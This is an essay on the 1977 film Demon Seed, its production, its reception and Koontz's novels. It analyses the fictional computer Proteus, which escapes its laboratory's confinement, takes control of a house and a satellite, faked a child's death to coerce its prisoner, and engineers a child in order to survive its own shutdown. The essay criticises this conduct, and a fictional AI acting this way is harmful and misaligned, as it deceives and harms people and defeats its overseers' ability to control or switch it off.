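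The staff at the institute easily turn Proteus off and it goes silent, although in some accounts it destroys itself before they can finish. By then it is too late for Susan, who has already given birth. Triskaidekafiles reasonably complains that someone should have shut Proteus down an hour earlier.

Frame Rated says that Proteus's only link to the outside world is the terminal in the basement, but Proteus also moves the telescopes and, as Pynadath mentions, commandeers the communications satellite Telstar to put itself on television. Either the basement terminal connects to far more than the house, or the laboratory was never as isolated as its staff believed. The Dissolve quotes Richard Schickel's complaint in *Time* that the plot has holes big enough for a dozen Proteuses, and agrees with him, but argues that the film follows the logic of a fever dream. That defence works for the polyhedron,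 but the route from the laboratory to the basement is plausible without it, because people do leave equipment connected.

### Is Proteus sincere about the sea?

The best case anyone makes for Proteus is its own speech refusing the mining work. Proteus says it is insane to kill a thousand billion sea creatures to satisfy "man's appetite for metal". It says that its owners care about the cobalt market and manganese futures, while it cares about the future of seashores, deserts and children, and that it will not help them in "the rape of the earth". Sci Fi Film Fiesta admits to suddenly supporting Proteus at this point, and Frame Rated calls Proteus "seemingly more ethical" than the people who made it.

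In the detailed recaps, Proteus first asks what the metal is for, then asks for the terminal, then takes over the house, and refuses the work only after it has imprisoned Susan. Its principles therefore can't excuse the break-in as self-defence, because nobody had threatened it yet. Frame Rated more or less puts the refusal first, which makes it seem that Proteus escapes because its owners are about to punish it.

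The same sequence also counts against the idea that Proteus's ethics are a pretext. Proteus has a captive in the basement and a plan that needs weeks of privacy, so it has every reason to keep the institute happy. Pynadath calls its idealism a design flaw and suggests that a more pragmatic evil AI would have done the minimum its contract required while pursuing its own projects. If Proteus were only pretending to care about the sea, it would have designed the mining program. Its refusal makes its owners more suspicious, which is fairly good evidence that its concern is sincere.

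Some of what Proteus says is less trustworthy than the rest. Frame Rated leaves open whether the growing emotion in its voice is real or put on to manipulate listeners. When Proteus tells Susan that her child will be the world's hope, the noble purpose is plainly an excuse. Paul Sherman argues that it wants a child so that its views on the environment will survive when its owners switch it off. That may be true, but it also wants to feel the sun on its face, as it tells Susan.

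Nearly everyone who writes about the film notices that Proteus refuses to take part in "the rape of the earth" but rapes a woman. The screenwriters almost certainly chose the word deliberately. Most reviewers simply call this hypocrisy, but McKenzie notes that people accept the destruction of less intelligent creatures for human purposes, including the apes in the leukemia research. She asks why a supercomputer shouldn't use humans in the same way if they are lesser creatures from its point of view. She regards Alex's wish to cure the disease that killed his daughter as in many ways as selfish as Proteus's wish for a child.

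That comparison is too generous to Proteus. A leukemia treatment would save other people's children, but it wouldn't bring back Alex's daughter. McKenzie's argument is a good reason to be uneasy about the apes and the fish, but it doesn't justify using Susan. If using weaker creatures is wrong, then it is wrong when Proteus does it to her. Susan can also say no in plain English, and Proteus has just insisted on its own right to refuse ICON.

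Proteus tells Susan that it would kill 10,000 children if their deaths were necessary for the birth of its own child, and calls this the "mathematics of necessity". It appears to reason about the sea in the same way. It adds up what it values, decides which outcome is best and lets others suffer the harm. This gives a better answer than ICON's on the mining program, since ICON doesn't seem to have considered the sea creatures at all. The film presents Proteus as sincere and right about one important thing, but this doesn't make it any safer to live with.

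### What an AI researcher and two students made of it

Pynadath's review is mostly jokes, but it treats the film as a set of research problems, such as intelligent homes and conversation. It is weakest on game theory, the study of how opponents choose when each one's best move depends on the other's. When Susan threatens to kill herself, Proteus immediately fakes the killing of a child to make her put down the knife, so it must have believed her threat. Pynadath wrongly says that Proteus recognises the threat as empty and ignores it.

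*How to deal with Evil AI* (Ni, 2024), a post about *Demon Seed* on the blog of an Emory University course on AI and film, asks why an AI would want to reproduce, since a machine need not share this human aim. The film partly answers this. Proteus expects its owners to switch it off, and Frame Rated points out that they would find this harder to do to a living person, because it would be murder. A wish to survive would be enough to produce the plan, even in a machine with no desire for a child for its own sake.

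Ni also asks how people can keep control of AI. A classmate, LaMari Sutton, replies that developers should first understand their models thoroughly, and shouldn't use them if the risks outweigh the benefits. This is sound advice, but it would have helped Alex only up to a point, because he could have understood Proteus's brain completely and still not known that the terminal under his living room was live.

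None of these writers links the film to technical work on confinement, and they document no influence on AI safety research.

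## How does the film's Proteus make Susan bear its child, and does she consent?

In the film, Susan Harris is a child psychologist who sees patients at home. She and Alex are separating, and their young daughter died of leukemia the year before. Horror News's *Film Review* attributes the break-up to that death, after which Alex threw himself into his work and Susan grew more distrustful of technology. She wants him to shout or throw something. Instead, in a line quoted by Isaacson (2025) in *The tradwife-ghost in the machine*, he tells her that seventy-three per cent of couples who separate are happy with it. When she calls the Proteus project dehumanising, he answers that a little child dying of cancer is dehumanising.

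The film's Susan has more people in her life than the reclusive Susan of the 1973 novel, so Proteus has more to use against her. She feels responsible for children in general, and McKenzie notes her complaint that society treats them as machines. Her patient Amy can't control her emotions, and Susan tells her that they are there to learn not to hide their emotions.

### Captivity, examination and the kitchen

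She Blogged by Night, a film blog, points out that nobody seems to miss Susan, although she has a full work schedule and a secretary. Proteus gets rid of the few people who come to the door, and she has no one to consult except the machine holding her prisoner.

Susan wakes from the electric shock tied down in the basement for medical tests. Paul Sherman writes that the scene contains no literal rape but is essentially the film's rape scene. That fairly describes how it feels to watch, although Proteus does rape her later. The tests give Proteus information about her body and show Susan that it can handle her whenever it likes.

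Susan passes out again and wakes in her own bed, where Proteus serves her a nutritionally balanced breakfast for her "morning fuel ingestion". She says she is not a motorcycle and throws the eggs at its camera. Proteus orders her to clean the lenses, and when she refuses, it heats the kitchen until she can't put a foot on the floor. Flames rise from the greasy stove. Susan holds out for hours before she faints. She Blogged by Night questions why the wooden table on this floor stays cool.

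A Game Rant piece on the film's computer calls Proteus harmful but "rarely cruel". The kitchen scene is hard to reconcile with that description, because Proteus tortures Susan over some egg on a lens, most likely to teach her that even a small refusal will be worse for her than obeying.

### The amygdala and the doorbell

Pain and confinement do not make Susan want a child, so Proteus also tries to change her feelings directly. It uses electrodes on her amygdala, a small cluster of nerve cells on each side of the brain that is involved in fear and other strong emotions. The idea was topical, since two Boston doctors, Vernon Mark and Frank Ervin, had published a book in 1970 on treating violent patients through electrodes in the same region. Stimulating the amygdala can set off fear or anger, but nobody has found a way to use it to make a person want a particular thing.

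Sherman describes the brain treatment as an ultimatum in which Susan can either cooperate or have Proteus alter her brain so that she does. This threat matters more to the question of consent than anything else Proteus says to her, because a real request has to allow for refusal and Proteus would not let a refusal stand.

Susan fights back, at one point with a flamethrower. When that fails, she picks up a carving knife and threatens to cut herself open rather than carry the child. Just then, Amy arrives for an appointment. Proteus says it will kill the girl unless Susan drops the knife, then shows her Amy being electrocuted by the doorbell. Susan drops the knife. Proteus tells her to look at the screen again, and she sees that Amy is unhurt. Proteus had fabricated the footage of her death.

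The trick exploits Susan's sense of duty to a patient. It also removes the option of suicide, the one form of refusal that Proteus can't overrule in either the film or the 1973 novel. Amy is still not safe, because Proteus goes straight on to its speech about the 10,000 children. Susan now knows that Proteus will threaten a child to control her, and that she can't trust the screens, her only view of the outside world.

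### The dead daughter and the good of humanity

Proteus also reminds Susan of her daughter, who died of leukemia. Frame Rated mentions that Proteus could have cured the girl. Chris Alexander, in his column *Shock Treatment*, says that Susan opposes the pregnancy and is repulsed by it, but still carries guilt and misery over her daughter's death. Proteus can use that guilt by presenting another birth as a way to make up for the loss, although Susan did not cause the leukemia and owes nobody a second child.

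Proteus also gives Susan a flattering role in its promise that the child will be the world's hope. Little White Lies, a British film magazine, quotes it telling her, "Our child will learn from you what it is to be human." The magazine takes the line seriously and sees Susan as the film's positive force, the person who can pass on the human traits worth keeping. That may be right, but Proteus is her captor, and the line is well suited to persuading a prisoner whose profession is looking after children. Pynadath makes fun of the promise in his mock plot summary, in which the daughter "will undoubtedly lead us all into a perfect world".

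The film gives few details of what the child would do for anyone, and The Dissolve's description of a "master plan with unclear ends" seems right. The benefit to Proteus is much clearer. According to Game Rant, Proteus understands people thoroughly but will never be accepted as a thinking being until it looks like the people who made it.

### Why does Proteus want her to agree?

Proteus does not need Susan's agreement to make her pregnant. It turns some of her cells into synthetic sperm and rewrites the genetic code so that the child will be its own. Joshua and the polyhedron can hold her down. Arguing with her, showing her things and pleading with her therefore seems like a waste of time, since Proteus expects its owners to switch it off soon.

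Proteus uses persuasion because it needs Susan to love the child. Proteus will probably be gone within weeks of the birth, and someone will have to feed the child, protect it and explain it to everyone else. A mother who hated the child could harm it before the birth or kill it afterwards. The restraints that can keep Susan in the basement for twenty-eight days can't make her a devoted parent for the next twenty years.

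This explains why Proteus is gentle at some moments and vicious at others. Screen Slate, in a 2022 notice for a New York screening, describes Proteus's voice as calm one moment and trembling with anger the next, always on the line between "soft coercion and violence". The soft coercion depends on the violence, because Proteus has already attacked Susan in the kitchen by the time it reasons with her about motherhood.

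### The impregnation and the galaxies

Susan eventually stops resisting. Proteus impregnates her that night with a metal instrument. As it does so, it tells her that it can't touch her as a man could, but can show her things that only it has seen. Romantic music plays while coloured triangles, stars and galaxies form and dissolve on the screen. Then everything goes dark and Proteus announces that "the child is in you now".

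This scene contains the film's only possible evidence that Susan has come to want this. Her face is calm throughout. Isaacson describes her expression as dreamy and thinks it may even signify erotic enjoyment. Sherman sees "a hint of a smile of contentment" afterwards.

The film scholar Christine Cornea offers a better explanation in *Science Fiction Cinema* (2007), in a passage reproduced in Collecting Koontz's *Demon Seed (Film)*. She compares the sequence with the ending of *2001*, where an astronaut travels through similar abstract light. Unlike *2001*, she says, *Demon Seed* makes it very clear that a machine produces the images, and that it means them to "seduce, pacify and placate the unwilling human victim". On this account, Proteus uses the images to calm Susan, so her calm is no better evidence of consent than what the 1973 Susan does under hypnosis.

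*Film Review* reads the galaxies more generously, as an attempt by Proteus to convey what seeing is like for a mind connected to radar scanners and radio telescopes. This can also be true, since Proteus may be proud of its view of the universe and sincerely want to share it. But it chose to show her the galaxies while it was raping her, when it could have done so at another time.

Isaacson complains instead that the music and lights encourage viewers to feel awe when they ought to be angry on Susan's behalf. Cornea's reading doesn't resolve this complaint, because a viewer can know that Proteus is using the images to quiet Susan and still be soothed by them. Cammell holds them on the screen long enough for that to happen.

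### A love story, or a bargain?

Writers on the film describe what happens to Susan in very different ways. Some describe what Proteus does. Scalar's account says that it "compels" her to bear its child, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that it rapes her. Other writers focus on Susan's response. She "gives in" according to Screen Slate, and she "finally succumbs to Proteus's threats" according to She Blogged by Night. Frame Rated goes furthest, saying that she "eventually consents, albeit under prolonged duress". Both kinds of description can be true, because Susan stops fighting and Proteus rapes her. Frame Rated's phrase is contradictory if "consents" means free agreement, but otherwise it describes coerced consent.

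According to *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’*, the film's Proteus has no deeper motive than wanting the child. Turner Classic Movies' one-line synopsis describes a computer that "falls in love with its creator's wife and terrorizes her", but the longer synopsis on the same page doesn't mention love and says that Proteus wants to impregnate Susan so that it can evolve into a human form. Proteus does fall in love in the 1973 novel, and in the 1997 rewrite it confesses that it loves Susan, so whoever wrote the short synopsis may have had one of the novels in mind.

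The film does hint that Proteus desires Susan. Soon after taking over the house, it turns a security camera to get a better view of her in the shower, which Sherman finds funny. Few people would believe that a man who spied on a woman, locked her in and tortured her was courting her.

The idea of a bargain is more serious, because Susan might get something out of it. Screen Slate calls her a grieving mother looking for closure and a new beginning. In Frame Rated's account, she consents when Proteus explains that it will make the child look like her dead daughter. This would make it easier to understand why she would accept four weeks of her life being taken up and a great deal of horror.

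Frame Rated probably places the revelation too early, though. In the other accounts, the likeness comes as a surprise in the final minutes, and McKenzie describes Susan looking on, perplexed. If she had already known, she would have had good reason to tell Alex and much less reason to attack what was in the incubator.

Even if Frame Rated is right, and even if Susan sincerely wants her daughter back, her agreement would not be free. Both sides of a bargain must be able to walk away from it, but Susan can't leave the house, and her alternatives to accepting are more pain, a dead patient or an altered brain. The offer would also be cruel, since Proteus would be using her grief to get what it wanted.

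She Blogged by Night wishes the film had looked more deeply into Susan's acquiescence, and this lack of depth is the film's biggest weakness on the subject of consent. Viewers see the pressure on her in detail and see her give way, but learn little about what she is thinking in between. She may believe some of what Proteus has told her, or she may have decided to survive and deal with the child later, and both are compatible with coercion.

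### Twenty-eight days, then five more

Susan's pregnancy lasts twenty-eight days, compared with about thirty-eight weeks from conception for a normal human pregnancy, and the speed shocks her. Meanwhile, Proteus builds an incubator. She gives birth at night under a tent-like structure with Proteus's help, and it puts the baby into the incubator before she can see it. This is a strange decision after all its effort to make her love the child, but Proteus may have guessed how she would react to the baby's appearance.

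Alex works out where Proteus has been and rushes home. Cinematic Catharsis (2017), a film blog, finds him "rather unconcerned" to learn that his machine has held his wife hostage and conceived a child with her. He and Susan go down to the basement, where Proteus tells them to leave the baby in the incubator for five days and then destroys itself.

They look inside at once and see something grotesque that looks like a robot. Susan wants to kill it. Alex tries to stop her, but she breaks the artificial umbilical cord and the incubator opens. A bulky metal figure with red discs for eyes gets up, comes towards them and falls over. McKenzie compares it to a monstrous Michelin man.

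The parents' quarrel over the incubator is revealing because neither of them yet knows what is under the metal. Susan's reaction is the clearest sign that Proteus has failed to win her over. She has had a month to get used to the pregnancy, yet when she sees the result, she first wants to destroy it. Her reaction is partly horror at how it looks, so it can't prove what she felt weeks earlier, but she would be unlikely to react this way if she had willingly agreed to have the child.

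Isaacson says that Alex sides with Proteus against his wife, placing the wonder of the technology above her safety and sanity. In his defence, Alex has lost a daughter and may be unable to bear losing another child, though he steps in before he knows that the creature looks like her. Perhaps he can't stand by while someone kills a living thing. Curiosity would also be in character for the scientist who built Proteus.

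The shell turns out to be an incubation casing. Alex pulls the plates away from the face and uncovers a human girl who looks exactly like the daughter he and Susan lost. McKenzie estimates the girl's age at about five. Neither parent tries to kill her now, and Alex holds her. She says "I'm alive" in the voice of Proteus, and the camera closes in on her eye until only a blue glint remains.

### Who is alive?

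*Film Review* takes the line to mean that Proteus has won, because it wanted to be let out of its box and now it is out. *Analysis of ‘Demon Seed’* agrees that Proteus has passed its mind into the child before the shutdown. The strongest evidence is the voice, along with Proteus's stated plan to live through its child. The blue glint also supports this reading. McKenzie notices the same glint in the lenses of the security cameras when Proteus takes control of them, so viewers have already learned to see a blue light in an eye as a sign of Proteus.

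But McKenzie also finds blue elsewhere. Susan wears it whenever she is not under Proteus's direct control, and Amy wears it in both her scenes. McKenzie takes blue to link Proteus with human emotion, which would make the last shot much less a sign of victory. The child falls over and speaks two words, but does nothing that only Proteus could do. The film doesn't reveal whether she remembers the laboratory or the kitchen.

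The girl's face and the way Alex cradles her support the idea that he and Susan have their daughter back. Isaacson thinks the ending does restore the family, but against Susan's will. The idea that the girl is their returned daughter is still the weakest account of who she is. Half of the dead daughter's genes came from Alex, so Proteus would have needed his genes or a record of hers to copy her exactly. Even a perfect copy would be like a twin born years later, without her sister's memories. The resemblance shows that Proteus thought Susan and Alex would be unable to kill a child who looked like their daughter, and it was right.

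The remaining possibility is that the child is somebody new. Stephen Bissette, in a 2020 book on the horror film *The Brood*, describes Proteus as "literally giving birth to itself", which sounds like the first reading. Yet he also calls the child "Proteus V", presumably as the successor to her father, Proteus IV. A new person fits how Proteus makes her, from Susan's cells and a code of its own. It also fits the promise that the child will learn from Susan what it is to be human, since a girl who was simply Proteus in another body would already have a fully formed mind.

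The words "I'm alive" don't establish who the child is, since they could come from a machine that had wanted a body, a dead girl who had come back, or a newborn able to talk. The voice makes it very hard to believe that nothing of Proteus has survived, but the film leaves open how much, and Cammell cuts away before anyone can question her.

Proteus has at least part of what it wanted, because its child is alive, people can't bring themselves to destroy her, and Alex is already holding her. Proteus also wanted Susan to love the child, but when the film ends Susan is still only looking at her.

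## How was the film made, sold and received?

Donald Cammell shot *Demon Seed* for MGM between June and August 1976, from a script he hadn't written. It opened in April 1977 to mixed reviews and did mediocre business. *Star Wars*, released less than two months later, soon overshadowed it. Cammell later said that the released film wasn't his vision, but he didn't say what MGM had changed.

### How Cammell got the job

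The producer Herb Jaffe bought the film rights soon after the 1973 novel came out, and his son Robert finished a script in 1975. These dates come from a 2010 Turner Classic Movies article by Kimberly Lindbergs, whose sources include Rebecca and Sam Umland's biography of Cammell. Roger O. Hirson shares the screenplay credit, but accounts of the production don't separate his work from Robert Jaffe's.

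Cammell was probably not MGM's first choice. The Dissolve says that Brian De Palma reportedly passed on the project, and the Scottish website Compulsion says that two other directors had quit before Cammell took over. He was a Scottish portrait painter turned filmmaker, known for *Performance* (1970), which he wrote and co-directed with Nicolas Roeg. In that film, a London gangster hides in the house of a reclusive rock star played by Mick Jagger. Warner Bros. disliked it so much that Cammell re-edited it three times to keep the studio from shelving it for good.

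Roeg went on to a successful career, while Cammell spent the next six years on projects that never got made. Lindbergs says Cammell took *Demon Seed* because he needed the money and the subject interested him. She also sees the decision as a response to losing the chance to produce *The Man Who Fell to Earth*, Roeg's 1976 science fiction film. In *Interview with Donald Cammell*, Del Valle (1998) insists there was no ill feeling between the two men. Yet in that interview, recorded in 1988, Cammell says Roeg's success after *Performance* aggravated "an already open wound".

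The Village Voice's *Vice Versa* says only that Cammell took the film "as a job". If so, the job suited him, because *Performance* is also about two people shut up in a house until one starts turning into the other, and Proteus wants to become human through its prisoner.

Cammell told MGM that he would direct only if Julie Christie starred. She had won an Oscar for *Darling* (1965) and had recently made *Don't Look Now* with Roeg. Lindbergs says that Christie admired Cammell's work and wanted more action-oriented parts, and that he welcomed her suggestions for changing the script. Lindbergs doesn't say what Christie suggested, so it is hard to tell how much she shaped the film's Susan. Christie had also played the title role in *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC serial about a woman whom a computer creates on instructions broadcast from space. The horror historian Stephen Bissette, whom Collecting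 Koontz quotes, finds it disturbing and fascinating that the same actress later played a woman who gives birth to a computer's child.

Before Christie committed to the film, Cammell was tailoring the script for Marlon Brando as Alex. According to Lindbergs, the studio refused to put two men as difficult as Cammell and Brando on one production, and Fritz Weaver got the part. Brando might not have taken it anyway. Chang (1996), in an essay on Cammell for *Film Comment*, says that the two men fell out around this time over Cammell's relationship with the teenage daughter of one of Brando's lovers.

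### What the screenwriters changed

In the 1973 novel, Susan Abramson has little company besides Proteus. The screenwriters gave her a profession, a patient, a dead daughter and a husband, Alex, who is responsible for Proteus. This solves a plot problem, because Alex connects the laboratory to the house and Proteus no longer has to find its victim by chance. It also makes the story partly about a marriage. Lindbergs sees the film as a study of scientific progress in a male-dominated field. That reading would be hard to apply to the novel, because its heroine has no connection with the scientists.

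The laboratory scenes make the film less claustrophobic than the novel, but they give Proteus people to argue with besides its prisoner. In the novel, Proteus has to justify itself at length in its own chapters, while in the film it can refuse the mining work in front of its owners. Audiences can agree with that refusal before they remember how Proteus is treating its prisoner.

A reader commenting on 366 Weird Movies' *Weird View Crew Demon Seed 1977* credits the filmmakers with adding the environmental theme, the marriage and the dead child. The commenter compares the novel to *The Collector*, John Fowles's story of a man who kidnaps a young woman, and says the film removed or scaled back most of the novel's trashiness. The film drops the nightly performances under hypnosis and Proteus's claims about Susan's orgasms, and it hides the impregnation behind a light show. These changes made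 the film less lurid but may also have hurt it commercially. The commenter finds it sometimes too silly to take seriously, yet not nearly sexy enough to have drawn a crowd.

The film leaves out the novel's hypnosis, which made Christie's job harder. A reader of the novel can attribute Susan's submission to a trance, but the film has to show a woman in her right mind giving up. The script gives Christie few lines to explain this, so she has to express most of it with her face. The Dissolve wrote that the film might not have worked at all with a lesser actress, and particularly praised the way she conveys the collapse of Susan's resistance.

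The screenwriters also changed the man whom Proteus kills. In the novel he is a stalker, and some readers will be relieved when he dies. In the film he is Walter Gabler, a decent colleague who has come to help, so his death makes Proteus more frightening and gives nobody a reason to be grateful to it.

### Giving Proteus a face and a voice

Proteus has no body, so Cammell usually shows the character as moving patterns on screens around the house. McKenzie describes the patterns as mostly blue and red, with an occasional blotch of green. The red tends to appear when Proteus is angry or a scene turns frightening. Shots from Proteus's cameras are stretched sideways, which makes even an ordinary room look slightly wrong.

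Much of the abstract imagery came from Jordan Belson, a Californian artist who had been making films of drifting light and colour since the 1940s. The Brooklyn Rail's *RE-ENTRY* (2011), an essay published after Belson's death, says that the production repurposed older footage of his. Radiant Circus' *FILMS SACRED AND PROFANE*, a report on a London retrospective, also says that the film used extracts from his work. Belson generally worked with lights, lenses and moving parts, which he filmed directly. Lindbergs praises his "stunning computer animation" for the film, but the footage was probably neither computer animation nor made for the film. The Berkeley film archive BAMPFA also credits Ron Hays, an artist known for images made with video synthesisers, so the more electronic-looking passages may be his.

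The Brooklyn Rail complains that Hollywood turned Belson's spiritual explorations into "sci-fi effects fodder". The shapes in his own films are meant for contemplation, but Proteus shows them to Susan to calm her while it rapes her. This use of Belson's work is unpleasant but suits the story, because Proteus also takes over other people's equipment.

Robert Vaughn, the star of the television spy series *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.*, voiced Proteus without a credit. His voice and Belson's animations are two of the most admired things in the film, and both may have been late replacements. The 366 Weird Movies commenter says that the actor Rene Assa originally played Proteus on screen, and that after the shoot the filmmakers removed all his footage, replaced it with Belson's animations and hired Vaughn at the last minute. The commenter cites no documents. The story fits the use of existing Belson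 films, which would have been a quick way to fill a gap, and Pynadath's note that Christie and Vaughn never met during production. But actors who supply only a voice often record it separately, so this is thin support.

Jerry Fielding, who had scored *The Wild Bunch* and some episodes of *Star Trek*, wrote the music. He experimented with musique concrète, which is composed from recorded sounds, and later reworked some of the results for orchestra. Ian Underwood performed electronic pieces that the film didn't use. Film Score Monthly released both the orchestral and the electronic music in 2003, on a CD shared with *Soylent Green*. MusicWeb International's *Soylent Green / Demon Seed* (2003) lists Fielding's half at thirty-nine and a half minutes. Another review, *Soylent Green / Demon Seed (soundtrack)*, calls his music largely electronic and ahead of its time. Audiences in 1977 would have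 heard a more orchestral score than that suggests, because some of the electronic tracks on the disc were not used in the film.

Production designer Edward Carfagno and special effects supervisor Glen Robinson created the physical side of Proteus. Thompson (2016), in *Why Demon Seed is the perfect companion piece to Black Mirror*, thinks the polyhedron could almost pass for modern computer graphics. Koontz says Cammell and Herb Jaffe made excellent use of a modest budget, though one hostile critic in 1977 thought the film was very expensive.

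### Did Cammell mean it to be funny?

Drew Hammond, who worked with Cammell on his last screenplay, told Chang that "Cammell planned the film as a comedy." Del Valle agrees, saying that Cammell found the idea of a woman and a machine reproducing together hysterically funny but that MGM did not.

Both men spoke after Cammell's death in 1996, and Del Valle also dates the production to 1978, a year after the film came out. Cammell's own explanation, in the part of the 1988 interview on the website drkrm, doesn't mention comedy. He calls *Demon Seed* "a very unhappy experience" and says his personality did not gel with studio people. According to him, the front office loved everything until it got his rough cut.

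The finished film has traces of comedy. A computer that calls breakfast "morning fuel ingestion" is funny, and LA Weekly's *Here Comes the Sun*, a notice for a Los Angeles retrospective, finds "macabre apocalyptic comedy" in the film. But the script also has a dead child and a grieving mother, and Christie plays Susan's suffering straight. Cammell may well have wanted a blacker and stranger film than the one MGM released, but it is harder to believe that he had shot something audiences would have recognised as a comedy.

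It is also unclear what MGM did to the rough cut. LA Weekly's *I Am a Bullet* says that the backers re-edited the film, and a post on the novelist Dennis Cooper's blog says that they took it away from Cammell during editing, but neither describes a missing scene. Cammell and the editor Frank Mazzola had become known for cutting *Performance* so that it jumps between times and places, and past and present seem to happen at once. Mazzola also edited *Demon Seed*, but that film tells its story mostly in order, perhaps because MGM rearranged it or because Cammell never planned to cut it like *Performance*.

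Koontz remembers the executives as enthusiastic throughout production and editing. Cammell was in a better position to know, though he had his own reasons for blaming the studio. SlashFilm's *This Dean Koontz Sci-Fi Film Might've Been A Cult Classic* follows Cammell's account and blames MGM for much of the film's failure. That goes too far, because nobody can say what was in the other version. Chang, who is sympathetic to Cammell, calls *Demon Seed* easily the least characteristic of his four films.

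### Selling Julie Christie

Koontz complained in 2010 that the studio spent very little on advertising and, shortly before the release, replaced a classy poster and stylish newspaper advertisements with a "sleazy minimalist campaign". He says executives had decided that science fiction never made money, so they sold the film as a sexual shocker in which audiences would see Christie naked. He thinks this put off science fiction readers, people who would be embarrassed to see such a film, and people who guessed that she would not appear naked. He adds that the audience for a sexual shocker was smaller than the studio had expected.

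Koontz is an interested party. He had hoped the film would lift his career, and he was writing more than thirty years later and playing the story for laughs. But other evidence supports him on the tone of the campaign. Lindbergs describes a poster of a partly clothed Christie on her back, with the line "Never was a woman violated as profanely." A San Francisco critic complained in April 1977 that an imaginative science fiction film "is foolishly being sold as a horror film". Perry Stewart of the *Fort Worth Star-Telegram* confirmed that the film had no nudity, although what it did show bored him.

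Koontz's explanation of the studio's motives is harder to check. MGM had released *Logan's Run*, a successful science fiction film, in the summer of 1976, so its executives had a recent reason to think the genre could make money. United Artists distributed *Demon Seed*, and Koontz doesn't make clear which company designed the new advertisements. Lindbergs also says the salacious campaign won the film a lot of attention, which is hard to reconcile with Koontz's claim that hardly anyone paid to see it.

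The advertising did the film lasting harm by presenting the rape of the main character as something to look forward to. Some critics then reviewed the film as if it did the same.

### What critics said in 1977

The film opened in Los Angeles and Philadelphia around 1 April, and the New York reviews appeared a week later, which may be why *Collecting Koontz* gives the release date as 8 April. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* called it "gadget-happy American moviemaking at its most ponderously silly" and thought Christie "too sensible an actress" to look frightened in such circumstances. Gene Siskel of the *Chicago Tribune* gave it one and a half stars out of four and said she had no business in junk like this.

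Rex Reed, in the New York *Daily News*, was angry rather than amused. He called the film "pure trash" and compared it to the self-indulgent filmmaking that he believed had nearly destroyed the industry in the 1960s. He may have been partly judging the director for his earlier film, *Performance*. When the film reached Britain in October, Patrick Gibbs of *The Daily Telegraph* found it "so silly and so nasty" that he refused to go on describing the plot. The nastiness probably explains Reed's anger better than the silliness does.

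The favourable critics mostly accepted that the story was preposterous and admired its handling. *Variety* praised the filmmakers for making a professional film from a risky story, and called the screenplay credible and literate. Kevin Thomas of the *Los Angeles Times* praised the film's style, intelligence and effort to make Susan's plight believable. Clyde Gilmour of the *Toronto Star* thought the light show might win its technicians an Oscar, but found the human relationships weaker. The film wasn't nominated, and *Star Wars* won the award for visual effects. John Pym, in *The Monthly Film Bulletin*, also found the relationship between Susan and Proteus undeveloped and wanted a more sympathetic computer.

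Thomas had one large reservation, writing that the film "cries out for a saving touch of sophisticated wit". If Hammond and Del Valle are right about Cammell's intentions, the director had wanted such wit and the studio had resisted it.

In *The Washington Post*, Gary Arnold made a similar point about sex. He said Cammell had ignored the "sci-fi sexual bondage satire staring him in the face" and turned a possible parable about the battle of the sexes into a celebration of a monstrous birth. Lawrence DeVine wrote in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* that a cynic might conclude all the costly science fiction was there to set up a kinky scene with Christie "spread-eagled at the mercy of a machine". He thought she and the audience deserved better.

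Arnold thought the filmmakers hadn't realized what their film was about, while DeVine thought they might have known and exploited it. DeVine's charge is more serious, but it fits the poster better than the film. The camera dwells on Christie tied down, but Cammell keeps most of the violence out of sight and gives viewers little reason to enjoy what they do see. Arnold's criticism has held up better. The film has the material for a satire on a husband who leaves his wife alone with his machines, but the filmmakers often seem too impressed by Proteus to make one.

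Several reviewers treated the rape as a joke. The headline over Canby's review called Proteus a "Computer Suitor", and Scott Macrae of *The Vancouver Sun* wrote that "even computers need a little nookie". Romola Costantino of Sydney's *Sun-Herald* called it the computer's "courtship", though she found it not at all erotic. The advertising probably encouraged this tone.

SlashFilm says that critics at the time mostly reviled *Demon Seed* as unwatchable garbage. Cammell remembered "respectable notices", and Koontz says that many critics were kind. The reviews fit Cammell's and Koontz's accounts better.

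### Sales and later reputation

The usual figure for the film's box office is $2 million. At the average American ticket price in 1977, a little over two dollars, that would be about 900,000 tickets. The real number could be twice as large if the figure counts only the distributor's share. Koontz says the film led to sales of nearly two million paperbacks worldwide in a year, which roughly matches even the higher estimate. He adds that few of those readers rushed to buy his next novel. The Japanese publisher evidently took the same approach as the advertisers, because its hardcover included six photographs of naked women, none showing Christie or a computer.

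The film's reputation has improved since then, but not by much. On Rotten Tomatoes, which collects reviews from every period, 57 per cent of twenty-eight critics are favourable. Metacritic's average is 55 out of 100, from nine critics. The Village Voice's *A Dean Koontz–Derived Genre Pound Cake* says that people easily dismissed the film in 1977 but that it now looks like a key example of its era's "queasily resonant pulp". Thompson calls it a hidden gem but admits that viewers could reasonably object to the rape and torture scenes as exploitation.

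Part of this new interest is in Cammell himself. He killed himself in April 1996, after the company that produced his last film, *Wild Side*, took it away from him and recut it. Critics then went back to his earlier films and found a pattern of studios spoiling his work. *Demon Seed* benefits from that story, but it has never been his admirers' favorite. A 75-minute documentary about his life spends roughly five minutes on it.

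Events have also made the film look less ridiculous. In 2022 Screen Slate connected it with the use of technology against people who can become pregnant. Observational Epidemiology's *I'm sure someone at the studio at some point described this project* (2026) remarks on how closely the film matches current stories about AI. The blogger doubts that many viewers of a retitled remake would guess the novel was more than fifty years old, but notes that the film's ideas were well established at least a decade before it was made. Cammell and his writers deserve more credit for how they used those ideas than for predicting anything.

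Nobody has made that remake. Koontz said in 2010 that excited producers approached him about once a year, and that he could only send them to MGM, which would rather earn nothing from the rights than sell them. He wasn't sure MGM still owned the rights. Warner Home Video had released the DVD in 2005, so some of those producers may have been asking the wrong studio.

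## What did Koontz change in 1997, and why?

Berkley Books published Koontz's rewrite of *Demon Seed* as a paperback in July 1997, and his afterword called it "an entirely new version". He kept the central idea, but Proteus now narrates the whole story, after Susan has defeated it. The producers who approached Koontz about a remake had probably read this version rather than the 1973 novel that Cammell filmed.

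The rewrite may not be much longer than the 1973 novel, even though Berkley's edition has 301 pages and the original had 182. One Goodreads reader remembers the new text as much longer, but another says the print is about double the usual size, and Collecting Koontz lists a book-club edition that fits the entire rewrite into 152 pages.

### A prisoner's statement

The rewrite opens with Proteus no longer able to see or hear. It can still produce words, which go into the transcript of some official proceedings, and it addresses most of them to Alex Harris. It misses voices, rain, wind and music, and it first begs to see, hear and live.

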